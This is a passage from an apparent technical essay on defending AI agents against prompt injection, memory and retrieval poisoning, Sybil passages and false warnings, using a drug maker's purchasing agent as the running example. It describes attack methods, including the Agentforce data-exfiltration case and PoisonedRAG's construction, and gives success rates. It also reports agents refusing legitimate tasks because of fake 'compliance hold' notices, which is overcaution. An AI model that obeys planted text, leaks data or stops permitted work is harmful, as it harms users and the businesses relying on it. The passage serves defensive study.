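Delay would do little against split-view poisoning, because the new owner of an expired domain can serve the false image for as long as they keep paying for the domain. Both remedies for front-running also depend on a moderator recognising the edit as bad, and a slightly wrong number in a little-read article could stay uncorrected for longer than any reasonable holding period.

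### An approved domain that expired

In September 2025 the security company Noma disclosed an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent platform. An attacker could type instructions into the description field of a public enquiry form. The text would do nothing until an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry, perhaps much later. The agent would then collect customer data and send it to an outside server.

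Salesforce's list of trusted domains was supposed to prevent the attack, but one domain on it had expired. According to O'Reilly, the researchers registered it for about five dollars. SecurityWeek reported that the attack had a good chance of going unnoticed because the data would have gone to a trusted domain.

The expired domain was a destination for data rather than a source the agent read, but a list of approved sources can fail in the same way. Someone approves a supplier's website, the supplier closes or changes its name, and a stranger buys the old domain while it is still on the list. The new owner can also send email from the old addresses, and it will pass every authentication check.

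Salesforce took back the domain and, as The Hacker News (2025) reported, began blocking its agents from sending output to addresses outside a trusted list. The fix is sensible, but someone has to keep this list current too. According to Noma, as quoted by Salesforce Ben, the new controls are partly meant to ensure that Salesforce maintains its trusted domains.

### Planted text that waits in memory

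Some agents save records of past tasks and add the relevant ones to the context later. Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, tested whether an instruction on a web page could affect a later session through these records. In their example, a seller hides an instruction in the product page for a game controller cover. The agent buys a cover as asked and saves everything it saw. Days later, the user asks it to research games on Reddit. The agent retrieves the shopping record as relevant and posts a favourable review of the seller's product. A rule that confines the agent to the website of its current task doesn't prevent this, because by then the task is on Reddit.

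The researchers built about 280 pairs of tasks on simulated shopping, forum and classified-advertisement sites. In each pair, the first task supplied the poisoned memory and the second took place on a different site. They compared three ways of wording the instruction: a plain command, a fake system notice about restoring the session, and a command to follow only if the agent was struggling. They ran the third version both normally and with faults that made 40% of clicks fail, reversed scrolling and scrambled typed text. The table gives the percentage of second tasks in which the agent carried out the attacker's action.

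| Model | Plain command | Fake system notice | "If struggling", no faults | "If struggling", with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 4.6 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8 | 22.3 | 6.4 | 23.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.5 | 14.5 | 6.0 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 1.8 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 4.3 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that "frustrated" agents are easier to manipulate, but the design doesn't really establish this. The planted text told the agent to act if its clicks weren't working, and the faults made that condition true. The runs with faults also allowed up to 37 steps instead of 15, which gave the attack more chances. The paper reports no results for the other two wordings with faults, which would have helped to separate these explanations. A simpler reading is that planted text can have no effect until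 a condition is met, which is worrying in itself. In the separate runs that tested for early activation, the instruction almost never took effect during the first task.

The percentages are a rough guide. For the main results, the researchers inserted the malicious text into the saved records and placed those records directly in the context. When agents browsed freely, they came across the poisoned page in 59% to 78% of first tasks. The study tested no defences and covered only complete, unedited records, not the summaries that many products keep. The models are about a year old, and each completed less than a fifth of its tasks.

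At the drug maker, an email from March could influence a payment in June, after the company has stopped trusting the sender. The harness could store each memory with its source and fetch time, and check whether the source is still approved before reusing the text. This works only if the source label is kept when the agent writes the memory.

### What the controls cost

A trusted timestamp replaces the author's typed date with one from an independent service. The author sends the service a hash of the document, and the service signs the hash together with the current time. This takes about a second and doesn't reveal the contents. The timestamp proves that the document existed by then, so nobody can backdate it, but the document may be older and its contents may be false. If Ranbaxy's instruments had stamped each stability measurement as they made it, the company could hardly have reported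 false test dates. A stamp on the finished report would have been correct but wouldn't have prevented the false dates. The drug maker can stamp whatever it receives, but only suppliers can stamp their measurements, so the main difficulty is persuading them to do it.

Approved sources need an expiry date. A program can look up every supplier's domain each night and suspend any that has lapsed or changed hands, with almost no slowdown. Some alarms will be false. Carlini and colleagues, for example, found domains whose records had briefly lapsed under the same owner. A person has to confirm that a supplier still exists and still uses the same bank account. If the company has 200 suppliers and each check takes 15 minutes, checking every quarter takes 200 hours a year, and a change could still go unnoticed for up to three months. Checking the bank account again just before a large payment makes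 more sense, despite the delay.

Version control adds little delay when the agent runs, since looking up a version in a register is faster than searching a document store. Most of the effort goes into keeping the register correct. If someone approves version 4 but forgets to register it, the agent will keep applying version 3.

Holding new material is the slowest control. Drug makers already quarantine incoming ingredients until the tests are done, so a certificate can wait with its lot. Most invoices could also wait a day. But a hold also delays corrections, and a company needs a supplier's warning about a contaminated lot immediately. If urgent messages skip the queue, an attacker who knows this will mark his own as urgent. One solution is to let new material stop an action immediately but not start one until the hold ends. A false alarm would then delay the company's work, but it couldn't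 put a bad lot into stock. A hold only helps if a person or program examines the material during it.

None of this helps much with attack A in a fresh document. Suppose the salesperson adds the hidden command at 9:00 and emails the certificate at once. The harness fetches it at 9:01, and the agent has accepted the lot by 9:02. Every timestamp is correct, the supplier's domain is current, and no later version exists. A hold would give the company time to compare the page with the extracted text, but that comparison would catch the command just as well without a hold. A rule that favoured the newest document would help the attacker, who can always write another one.

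## Accuracy: false content from a correctly identified source

A certificate can pass every check described so far and still be false. The one in attack C, for example, lists the assay as 99.2% when the true value is 91.0%. How much provenance controls can help depends on who typed the false figure.

### A dishonest supplier and a stolen account

A dishonest supplier could know that the lot fails and type 99.2 anyway. The signature would be genuine, and the laboratory would confirm the figure if the drug maker called. Provenance helps mainly afterwards, because the supplier can't easily deny having signed. That may deter a company that wants to keep its customers, but it doesn't stop the agent from accepting the lot.

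Now suppose the supplier is honest, but a criminal has stolen a password for its certificate system. The system signs whatever a logged-in user issues, so the signature verifies here too. (A thief would more likely use a stolen account to announce new bank details, which is a false statement of the same kind.) This time a phone call would reveal the false certificate, provided the drug maker uses a number it already has, because the laboratory's own records still show 91.0%. But the supplier's good record makes the false certificate more likely to be believed, because years of accurate certificates and a clean audit are reasons to trust anything the account issues.

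The drug maker's own laboratory test would expose the false figure in both cases, but no such test exists for most of what the agent reads, such as a delivery date or a change of address.

### Steering an agent without a command

Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that false statements are a general way to control agents, and that defences against planted instructions miss them. He compares two messages that an AI travel agent might find on a ticket seller's website. Both give a price of £100. The first also includes an instruction to ignore cheaper competitors, which a filter might catch. The second promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. This is an ordinary offer, and the agent should accept it if it is true. If it is false, the seller has obtained the user's money without giving the agent any instructions.

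The agent has to use some of what it reads, so the problem is to work out which claims to believe. Schlichtkrull doubts that the wording can settle it. People are poor at spotting lies from the text alone, and language models can imitate the style of reliable writing. The agent therefore has to look for evidence outside the document, as a journalist would. He proposes five steps, borrowed from research on automated fact-checking:

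1. Choose the claims that are worth checking.
2. Search for evidence for and against them.
3. Assess how reliable each source is.
4. Decide whether to believe the claim.
5. Explain the decision to the user.

People already attack software this way. Schlichtkrull cites a 2025 report that sellers were posting fake eBay listings for a scarce graphics card to trick buying bots. The listings included text that warned human shoppers away.

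A test of 19 language models used 60 scenarios in which a research agent finds a misleading document and must decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. On average, the agents included 88.6% of the documents. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, included 61.7%. Fake charities fooled nearly every model nearly every time.

He then added a sentence refuting the document, a critical note about its source, or both. With GPT-4.1, the share passed on fell from 90% to 45% with the refutation, 25% with the source note and 6.7% with both. The source note reduced the share more than the refutation did for all 19 models. This is encouraging for provenance controls, since a note about a source is useful only if the agent knows who the source is.

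The experiment's conditions favour fact-checking more than a real deployment would. Schlichtkrull supplied correct refutations, so he tested whether models heed a good check, not whether they can produce one. Every document in the test was also an attack, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The drug maker would also have no critical note about an approved supplier that had never lied before.

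### Cost, and claims that nobody else can confirm

Each check needs more searches and model runs, which makes the agent slower and more expensive. Schlichtkrull proposes checking only the claims that could do harm. This suits a certificate quite well, since perhaps a dozen figures decide whether the lot is acceptable. It works less well for open-ended research, where the agent may not know which claim matters until it has reached a conclusion.

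The checks are also unreliable. Schlichtkrull puts the accuracy of the best fact-checking systems of the time at 60–65% on real-world claims. Newer models are probably more accurate, but an agent that refused to act whenever one of those systems flagged a claim as doubtful would have delayed many legitimate tasks. Attackers can also plant false evidence where the checker is likely to search.

I think the lack of a second source is a more serious objection than either of these. After an earthquake, donors want to give at once, and a fraudulent appeal may be days old before anyone writes about it. Published fact-checks help with recurring rumours, but nobody has published anything about the assay of one lot of one ingredient. Until the drug maker tests a sample, only the supplier has tested the lot. If the agent searches the web, it may find nothing, or only copies of the supplier's figure.

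The agent needs a rule for claims it can't check. When the stakes are low, it might accept the claim and record it as unconfirmed. When the claim is about a batch that will go into a medicine, the sensible rule is to wait for the test.

### Poisoned document stores

Most experiments on false content plant it in the document store of a retrieval system, which researchers call retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out the basic attack. A planted text has to do two jobs: the search must retrieve it, and the model must then believe it. They therefore built each text from two parts:

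P = S ⊕ I

Here ⊕ means joining two texts. S gets the text retrieved, and I contains the false answer. An attacker who knows nothing about the search system can use the expected question as S, since no text is more similar to the question. For I, the researchers had a language model write about 30 words supporting the false answer. For "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", the model produced a false story in which Tim Cook left Apple for the job.

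They planted five such texts for each of 100 questions in a store of 2.7 million passages, and the system retrieved five passages per question. With Google's PaLM 2, it gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The size of the store gave no protection, because the planted texts only had to rank above the few passages relevant to the same question. Removing exact duplicates changed nothing, since the planted texts all differed. Retrieving 50 passages instead of five helped, but the attack still succeeded 41% of the time on one dataset. An agent that searched in several steps gave the false answer to 52–72% of questions.

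They also varied how many of the five retrieved passages were planted:

| Planted passages among five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes PoisonedRAG as effective only when planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. The 48% in the first column is consistent with this only if many of the other four passages were irrelevant, which is quite likely in a store of this kind. If so, a single planted text can be the majority of the passages that address the question.

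#### Newer models

Later attacks need only one passage. The attack in the 2025 paper presents the false answer as an update to older sources, confirmed by the latest records. The attack in *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) mentions the correct answer and gives a reason it is supposedly wrong. For a television season with 23 episodes, the passage gives the number as 24 and attributes the "misconception" of 23 to summaries that counted a two-part finale as one episode.

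They tested these attacks on eight models, using questions each system had already answered correctly. On GPT-5.5, a single passage in the PoisonedRAG style succeeded 30% to 46% of the time, depending on the dataset, while the false update succeeded 69% to 91% of the time. Models seem to have become better at resisting a bare assertion than a false explanation of why the old answer is out of date. This is a problem for the drug maker, whose specifications really do get updated. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) also found wide differences between models, with success rates of 46.7% on GPT-5.3, 60% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% on Llama 4, though some of its planted texts contained harmful instructions and not just false facts.

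Zhurekbay and colleagues then tried five published defences. The table gives the range across three datasets for GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model in this part of the study.

| Defence | How it works | False update | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 80–91% | 62–77% |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the question before searching | 74–94% | 48–77% |
| TrustRAG | Filters out passages that look inconsistent | 69–74% | 33–55% |
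| InstructRAG | Tells the model to be sceptical | 16–37% | 19–28% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from groups of passages separately, then votes | 12–33% | 8–37% |
| AstuteRAG | Compares the passages with what the model already knows | 4–8% | 8% |

AstuteRAG appears clearly best in these tests, but the drug maker could not expect the same results from it. The test questions concern public facts that a large model may well have learned in training, whereas the assay of a lot made last month is not in any model's training data. Even on public facts, AstuteRAG let the false update through 52% to 77% of the time with the smaller GPT-5-mini.

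#### What counts as a success

These studies count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the output, even in a sentence that rejects it. To examine how much this matters, Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, saved four Llama 3 8B answers to each question: with and without planted text, and with and without a defence. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually need facts from two documents, one planted passage put the attacker's answer into 60 of 100 outputs. The TrustRAG defence removed it from 20 of those outputs and introduced it into 20 others, so the total stayed at 60.

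They then read all 40 changed answers. Of the 20 removals, 16 were real. Of the 20 introductions, only six endorsed the false answer, and the other 14 mentioned it while questioning or rejecting it. When a second language model judged endorsement across all 100 questions, the undefended system had 35 bad answers and TrustRAG had 11, so the scoring had obscured a defence that worked fairly well.

A simple instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence made things worse, raising endorsement from 35% to 61%. Sceptical instructions helped GPT-5.2 a lot, as the table shows, but in the same study they did almost nothing for Mistral 7B, where the denial attack on HotpotQA fell only from 94% to 92%. Small models seem unable to make much use of advice to be sceptical.

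### A few false memories

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) reports that poisoning 1.2% of an agent's memory cut its accuracy from 0.85 to 0.30, a figure that circulated that year. Karunanidhi works for Quantify Labs and builds the memory system he tested, but most of his results are unfavourable to it.

The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answer to each question in a long chat history. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three short exchanges asserting a wrong answer. In one case the user had 20 Spotify playlists and the planted exchanges gave the number as 15, an error that a filter could catch only if it knew the correct number. The exchanges contained no instructions, and their only trick to improve their ranking was reusing the question's wording. The system's screening caught 83% of indirect prompt injections on another benchmark, but it refused none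 of the 360 planted memories.

The three false entries made up only 1.2% of each history of about 250, but all three were aimed at the one question the test would ask. They took three of the 15 places in the retrieved context, and one of them ranked first every time. A store with random errors in 1.2% of its entries would do far better. Still, an attacker could easily guess the questions a purchasing agent asks. Adding more true entries also may not help enough. With GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, *MemPoison* (2026) still measured corruption rates of about 39% to 44% in memories holding 500 records.

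Karunanidhi's system also used provenance. It ranked each memory by a sum whose main terms were similarity to the question and trust in the channel it came through:

score = w_s · similarity + w_t · trust + …

Trust was 0 for outside material and 0.7 for internal material, so an outside memory outranks an internal one if its advantage in similarity is greater than 0.7 · w_t / w_s. At the product's shipped weights (w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60), that margin was 0.175. The planted memories had an advantage of 0.32 because they echoed the question, and the defence had no detectable effect. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the margin to 0.544, and accuracy recovered from 0.30 to 0.475.

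However, the stronger setting worked by shutting out nearly all outside material. In a further test with no attack, where the true answers came through the outside channel, no true evidence reached the model and accuracy fell from 0.858 to 0.042. This would badly impair a purchasing agent, because every supplier's certificate comes from outside. Karunanidhi suggests admitting outside material but capping its share of the context, though he hasn't tested this. A cap would not help against attack C, since the false certificate may be the only document about the lot.

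### Counting sources instead of passages

Provenance can do more for accuracy when several documents bear on the same claim. Suppose the agent looks up the lot's assay and retrieves five passages. Three come from the supplier's customer portal (the certificate, a shipping summary and a product page) and give 99.2%. The other two, one from a contract laboratory's report and one from the drug maker's own laboratory, give 91.0%. The false 99.2% figure wins by 3 to 2 if each passage has one vote, but loses by 2 to 1 if each source has one vote.

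To count this way, the harness would work through these steps:

1. Run the model on each passage separately and note the figure it finds.
2. Attach the source to each figure, using the harness's own record of where the passage came from and never the passage's text.
3. Merge all figures from one source into a single vote.
4. Find out where each source got its figure, and merge sources that share an origin.
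5. Accept the leading figure only if at least two independent sources support it and it has a clear majority. Otherwise, hold the lot and ask a person.

The fourth step is the hardest and matters most. Suppose any one source has a 10% chance of giving the attacker's figure. With three independent sources, the chance that at least two do so is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. But if one of the three merely copies another, those two always agree and always form a majority. The chance is then back to 10%, exactly as if the company had asked one source.

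This kind of copying is common. A distributor may retype the manufacturer's certificate on its own letterhead, and a price comparison site may take its data from the portal. Even two laboratories are less independent than they look if the supplier chose the sample that both tested.

#### Passages that only look independent

An attacker can fake agreement among passages. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, planted six passages supporting the same false answer. ("Sybil" is the security term for one party posing as many.) In each test, the model also received two passages with the correct answer and two filler passages. Qwen2.5-72B gave the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time when the six passages were near-copies and 22.8% of the time when they were worded differently from one another.

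The copies were still harmful. The model answered correctly only 16.4% of the time with them and 19.2% with the varied passages. With the copies, it mostly declined to answer or gave an answer that was neither correct nor the attacker's, and an attack success rate doesn't count these failures.

Filtering out similar text is an imperfect remedy. A filter based on shared words caught every group of near-copies but none of the varied groups. One based on meaning caught 98.6% of the varied groups, but at that setting it also flagged 12.1% of honest pairs of passages on the same topic. Honest sources that describe the same fact tend to resemble each other too. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) found in simulations that similarity between reports was a poor guide to whether they had a common origin. Quadrupling the true number of origins barely changed the inferred number. The harness has to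 get the origin from records kept outside the text.

Giving better sources more weight doesn't solve the problem by itself. Methods for settling conflicting claims in databases typically choose the value v with the largest total weight:

v* = argmax_v Σ w(s), summed over the sources s that give v

The more fake sources an attacker adds, the more combined weight they have. *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (2026) analyses four such algorithms. One has some protection against a single fake source but none against several working together. Counting by source is therefore safe only if new sources are hard to create. The drug maker could restrict votes to companies it has vetted, so that ten newly registered websites would have no votes, but it would still depend on catching forged sources.

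#### How well voting works

Researchers have tested the first step, answering from passages in isolation, more than the rest. In Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests, RobustRAG's vote cut the false update's success rate on GPT-5.2 from 82% to 20% on one dataset and from 91% to 33% on HotpotQA. Some of the remaining 33% is probably an artefact, because in Dahal and Xiong's experiment at least 13 of 100 HotpotQA answers contained the attacker's string before anyone had planted anything.

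Dahal and Xiong also tested an adapted version of RobustRAG's vote, using a model to judge whether the system endorsed the false answer. On the Natural Questions dataset, with one planted passage, the vote reduced bad answers from 42% to 20%, while TrustRAG reduced them to 7%. Voting can't help when the attacker supplies nearly all the passages, and with five planted passages it endorsed the false answer on 57% of the questions that the judge could decide, compared with 3% for TrustRAG.

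Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, make some use of the source's reliability. Their system answers from each document separately, uses a small model to test every pair of answers for contradiction, and keeps the largest set of documents that don't contradict one another, breaking ties in favour of higher-ranked documents. They prove that if the contradiction test makes no mistakes and fewer than half the documents are corrupt, the method keeps exactly the honest ones. If the test does make mistakes, the proof requires a large number of documents, of which at most a fifth are corrupt.

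In the portal example, three of the five passages are false, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The three agree with one another and form the largest set, and the ranking isn't used because there is no tie. If the harness first merges the portal's passages into one document, only one of the three remaining documents is false, and with a perfect contradiction test the method would pick the two from the laboratories. Knowing the source would therefore help here, though neither RobustRAG nor ReliabilityRAG merges documents by source.

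Isolating documents makes it harder to answer questions that need two of them, such as when one passage contains the lot number and another the assay. But letting a model reason across documents also exposes it to attack. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang and Shu (2026) spread a false argument across material that misleads a model when it combines the documents. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, and models with stronger reasoning were more vulnerable. Their defence is again to isolate the documents.

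Voting is a second-best way to establish an assay result, because the drug maker's own test of a properly drawn sample should outweigh any number of certificates. Voting suits claims that several parties could know, such as whether a supplier has moved or a regulator has recalled a product.

### False warnings

All of these controls make an agent slower to act, which may be what an attacker wants. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested whether a made-up warning could stop an agent from doing legitimate work. He took 51 office tasks that an agent should complete and added a notice headed "URGENT COMPLIANCE HOLD" to a document or note that an outsider could have written. The company's actual records showed no such hold.

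The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed without the notice but not with it. "Cautious" means the developer also instructed the agent to put restraint first.

| Model | Normal instructions | Cautious instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |

Gemini completed 96% of the tasks under both sets of instructions when there was no notice, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. The cautious instructions lowered GPT-5.4's completion rate even without a notice, so some of its failures had other causes.

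The agents sometimes reacted more to alarming words than to the facts. In seven document tasks with a real legal hold, DeepSeek always stopped when the text was phrased as a warning and never stopped when the text only stated the facts. This difference disappeared in a second set of tasks about publishing documents, so it may depend on the setting.

Xiao then gave the agents a trust label for each piece of content and told them to check any warning against the official records, or the underlying content, before stopping. In 15 document tasks with false warnings, Gemini's completion rate rose from 13% under the cautious instructions to 100%, DeepSeek's from 27% to 100%, and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 73%. These gains came partly from removing the cautious instructions, since with normal instructions the three models had already completed 100%, 80% and 67% of the tasks, respectively. In the publishing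 tasks, GPT-5.4 improved only from 31% to 38%.

Xiao assigned the labels himself, so they were also certain to be correct. When he forged them but left the official records alone, the agents still completed most of the document tasks, apparently because they looked at the records. In the publishing tasks, forgery raised Gemini's refusal rate from 25% to 38%. When he changed the official records as well, the agents refused at least 93% of the document tasks, which was the right response to the changed records.

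Checking the source can backfire when a low-trust document contains something that should stop the agent. Xiao tested this with confidential material in documents labelled as low-trust. In the publishing tasks, Gemini leaked the material in four of seven cases with normal instructions and in one with source-aware instructions, but GPT-5.4's leaks rose from two to three. Seven cases are too few to show a trend, but the leaks show that the method doesn't reliably protect secrets.

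False warnings are easy to write. A supplier could email the drug maker's agent every week to report contamination in a competitor's lots. If new material is allowed to stop an action immediately, each email delays production, and a medicine in short supply may run out. The drug maker could let an unconfirmed warning hold a lot for a fixed time, and extend the hold only if the quality department, a regulator or a test supports the warning. Official records won't include a new kind of contamination, so the agent shouldn't treat the lack of a matching record as proof that the warning is false, and someone has to test the lot.

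## Authority: what a document may be allowed to decide

Suppose the supplier sends a genuine invoice for $48,000 that also lists a new bank account. The signature is valid, the invoice is the latest version, and the amount matches the purchase order. The agent can reasonably use the amount. It should not use the new bank account, even if the supplier's own staff typed it, because the drug maker's finance department decides where payments go and has a procedure for confirming changes.

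ALCOA has no term for this difference. Its requirements help a reader decide whether to believe a record, whereas authority is the right of a source to decide what the agent does. Drug regulation covers authority in separate rules, such as the one that lets only Qualified Persons certify a finished batch. Employees learn the rest from job descriptions and training, but for an agent someone has to write the limits down, decision by decision:

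| Source | What the agent may take from it | What it may not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of analysis | The claimed test results | That the lot needs no further check |
| Invoice | The amount and due date | The payee |
| Supplier's email | Delivery dates, questions | Any approval |
| Quality manager's signed entry | Approval of the lot it names | The payee, or any other lot |
| Finance department's supplier register | The payee | Whether a lot is acceptable |

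A label of only "trusted" would omit most of this information, because the quality manager and the finance department are trusted for different things.

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of the rule. It divides what the agent has seen into trusted material K (the user's request, the developer's policy and the tool descriptions) and external material G (everything the agent reads while working). K must permit an action's operation and target, but the other inputs may come from either. If the user asks the agent to pay account B and the invoice has an instruction to pay account C, the agent can take the amount from the invoice but not the account.

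An invoice has to influence the agent that pays it, so a document's influence on an action is not in itself a sign of an attack. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) discusses guardrails that measure influence and therefore make legitimate tool use look like an attack.

### Biba's rule, and why one email can stop an agent

Kenneth Biba, of the MITRE Corporation, worked out in the 1970s how a computer could keep unreliable data from corrupting reliable data. His model gives an integrity level to every subject (a running program) and every object (such as a file). In its strict form, a subject s and an object o must satisfy two rules:

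s may read o only if i(o) ≥ i(s)

s may write to o only if i(o) ≤ i(s)

Here i is the integrity level. Together the rules let information flow from high integrity to low but never the other way.

Suppose the drug maker uses two levels, high for its own registers and low for all outside documents. Accepting a lot changes the stock register, so the agent must be at the high level to do it. But an agent at that level isn't allowed to read the supplier's certificate, so it can't do the job.

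Biba also described a more flexible version, the low-water-mark policy. The agent may read anything, but its own level then falls to the level of what it read:

i(s) becomes min(i(s), i(o))

The agent starts at a high integrity level, but opening one outside email lowers it for the rest of the task. The agent can then no longer accept a batch of goods or pay an invoice, even if the email was about something unrelated, such as parking.

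A third version, the ring policy, keeps every level fixed and lets any subject read anything. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, this policy assumes that subjects process their inputs correctly. An agent with no defences relies on the same assumption, which prompt injection shows to be false.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft measured how much utility an agent loses under the low-water-mark approach. They gave a basic GPT-4o agent a single label for its whole context and blocked consequential actions once untrusted text had entered that context. With no attack under way, the agent's utility fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on AgentDojo's banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on its Slack tasks. Utility didn't fall on travel tasks, because the policy let many travel tools run in an untrusted context as long as no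 confidential data leaked.

### Clark and Wilson's certified steps

David Clark and David Wilson argued in 1987 that businesses need a different model from the military. A business routinely takes in unreliable data, such as orders, invoices and delivery notes, and has to turn some of it into reliable records. Biba's strict rules provide no ordinary way to do this.

Their model divides data into constrained items, which the company must keep correct, and unconstrained items, which can contain anything. The stock register is constrained and an incoming certificate is unconstrained. Only certified programs, called transformation procedures, may change a constrained item. For every possible input, a procedure that takes in unconstrained data must either convert it into a valid constrained item or reject it. The system also keeps a list of which people may run which procedures on which data.

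The other half of the model is separation of duties. Clark and Wilson's example is a purchase, which has four steps: authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice, and authorising payment. If a different person does each step, and nobody pays until the first three agree, fraud needs several conspirators. In addition, the person who certifies a procedure may not run it.

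The purchasing agent undermines this arrangement if it does all four steps in one context, because a single planted passage could affect all of them. Running four copies of the same model wouldn't help much if they all read the same email. Nobody can certify that a language model meets the requirement to handle every possible input, so the certified step has to be ordinary code or a person, with the model doing the work around it.

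### CaMeL: following labels through a program

Any part of a model's context can affect anything it writes, so one label for the whole context is crude. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, moves the plan from the context into a program, where software can label each value separately.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses two models. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but no outside documents, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A "quarantined" model reads the documents but has no tools, and can only return values to the program. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that allows or refuses the call based on these labels.

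For the drug maker's lot, the plan might look like this:

```
certificate = read_file("certificate-4471.pdf")
assay = ask_quarantined_model("Extract the assay", certificate, output=number)
if assay >= 95:
    accept_lot("4471")
```

The interpreter would label the values as follows:

1. The certificate's text gets the label "supplier".
2. The assay also gets the label "supplier", because the quarantined model took it from the supplier's text.
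3. The result of the comparison, true or false, inherits the same label.
4. The lot number passed to the acceptance tool gets the label "user", because it came from the user's request.

If the policy checks only the inputs to the acceptance tool, it allows the call because the lot number came from the user. The hidden command in attack A can't directly cause a tool call, because the only model that reads it has no tools and returns only a number. But the command could make that model return 99.2, which would have the same effect as the false certificate in attack C.

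The policy has missed that the supplier's number decides whether the last line runs at all. Programmers call this an implicit flow. CaMeL has a strict mode that counts it, by adding the labels of the governing conditions to the label of the call:

label(call) = label(inputs) ⊔ label(conditions)

The symbol ⊔, called a join, combines two labels and keeps every source in either. The call's label is now "user and supplier", so a policy that reserves acceptance for the company's own sources blocks the call. This stops attack C, but it also blocks acceptance of every honestly reported lot, because a true 99.2 carries the same label as a false one. The user asked for a decision based on the supplier's figure, and strict tracking forbids that.

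Implicit flows are also easy to miss. Garby and colleagues, who developed a formal version of these labels in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), found that CaMeL's interpreter overlooks some of them. Suppose the plan worked like this:

```
acceptable = True
if assay < 95:
    acceptable = False
```

If the certificate falsely gives 99.2, the interpreter skips the last line, so "acceptable" never gets the supplier's label, even though the supplier's number determined its value.

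*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, has the same gap. It also lets untrusted data influence which of a plan's existing branches the agents follow. Restricting the data to existing branches limits the harm, because a certificate can't add a payment to a plan that had none. But the supplier of a bad lot only needs the agents to accept the lot instead of rejecting it.

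### FIDES: hiding text from the planner

CaMeL's plan can't change in response to what the agent reads. FIDES, the design that Costa and colleagues propose, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses each step after the last one. It uses two integrity labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted:

T ⊔ U = U

When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name, so the model's context stays trusted. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model process it. The planning model can also read the contents itself, but its context then becomes untrusted and the agent loses access to consequential tools.

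This works well when the agent only has to move text around. The planner can have three emails summarised and the summary sent to a colleague without reading the emails. The acceptance task is harder because the next step depends on the certificate's contents. For such tasks, FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed type and record that type in the label. To check whether the assay is at least 95%, the planner would get back only true or false, labelled "untrusted, one bit". A policy may allow consequential actions based on this answer because one bit can't carry an instruction.

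Costa and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that checks whether an email contains a meeting request and then creates a calendar entry. The risk seems acceptable there, but it isn't for the drug maker, because one false bit is enough to put a bad lot into stock. Limiting the size of an answer restricts what an attacker can tell the planner, but it doesn't limit the damage from a wrong answer.

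In tests on AgentDojo, planted instructions succeeded 152 times against the basic agent and never against FIDES with its policies on. The zero is less informative than it looks because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it, so no attack could arrive through a field they had wrongly trusted. The more interesting result is the gain in utility. With policies enforced, FIDES completed 52.5% of banking tasks and 47.6% of Slack tasks, compared with 37.5% and 20.0% for the basic agent under similar policies. Many of the remaining banking failures were tasks that required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy blocks by design.

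### Verification as a change of label

Clark and Wilson's model offers a way through, because it lets a certified procedure turn unconstrained data into constrained data. In terms of labels, the procedure checks an untrusted value and issues a trusted one. Security researchers call this endorsement, and *The LLMbda Calculus* includes an explicit "endorse" operation for it. The drug maker's plan needs one more line:

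```
certificate = read_file("certificate-4471.pdf")
claimed = ask_quarantined_model("Extract the assay", certificate, output=number)
assay = verify_assay(lot="4471", claimed=claimed)
if assay >= 95:
    accept_lot("4471")
```

The verification step is ordinary code that the quality department has certified. It does the following:

1. Check that an approved supplier signed the certificate and that the certificate is for lot 4471.
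2. Fetch the result of the drug maker's own test on a sample from that lot.
3. Compare this result with the supplier's figure, allowing for normal measurement error.
4. If they agree, return the company's own result with the label "verified assay, lot 4471". Otherwise, stop and alert a person.

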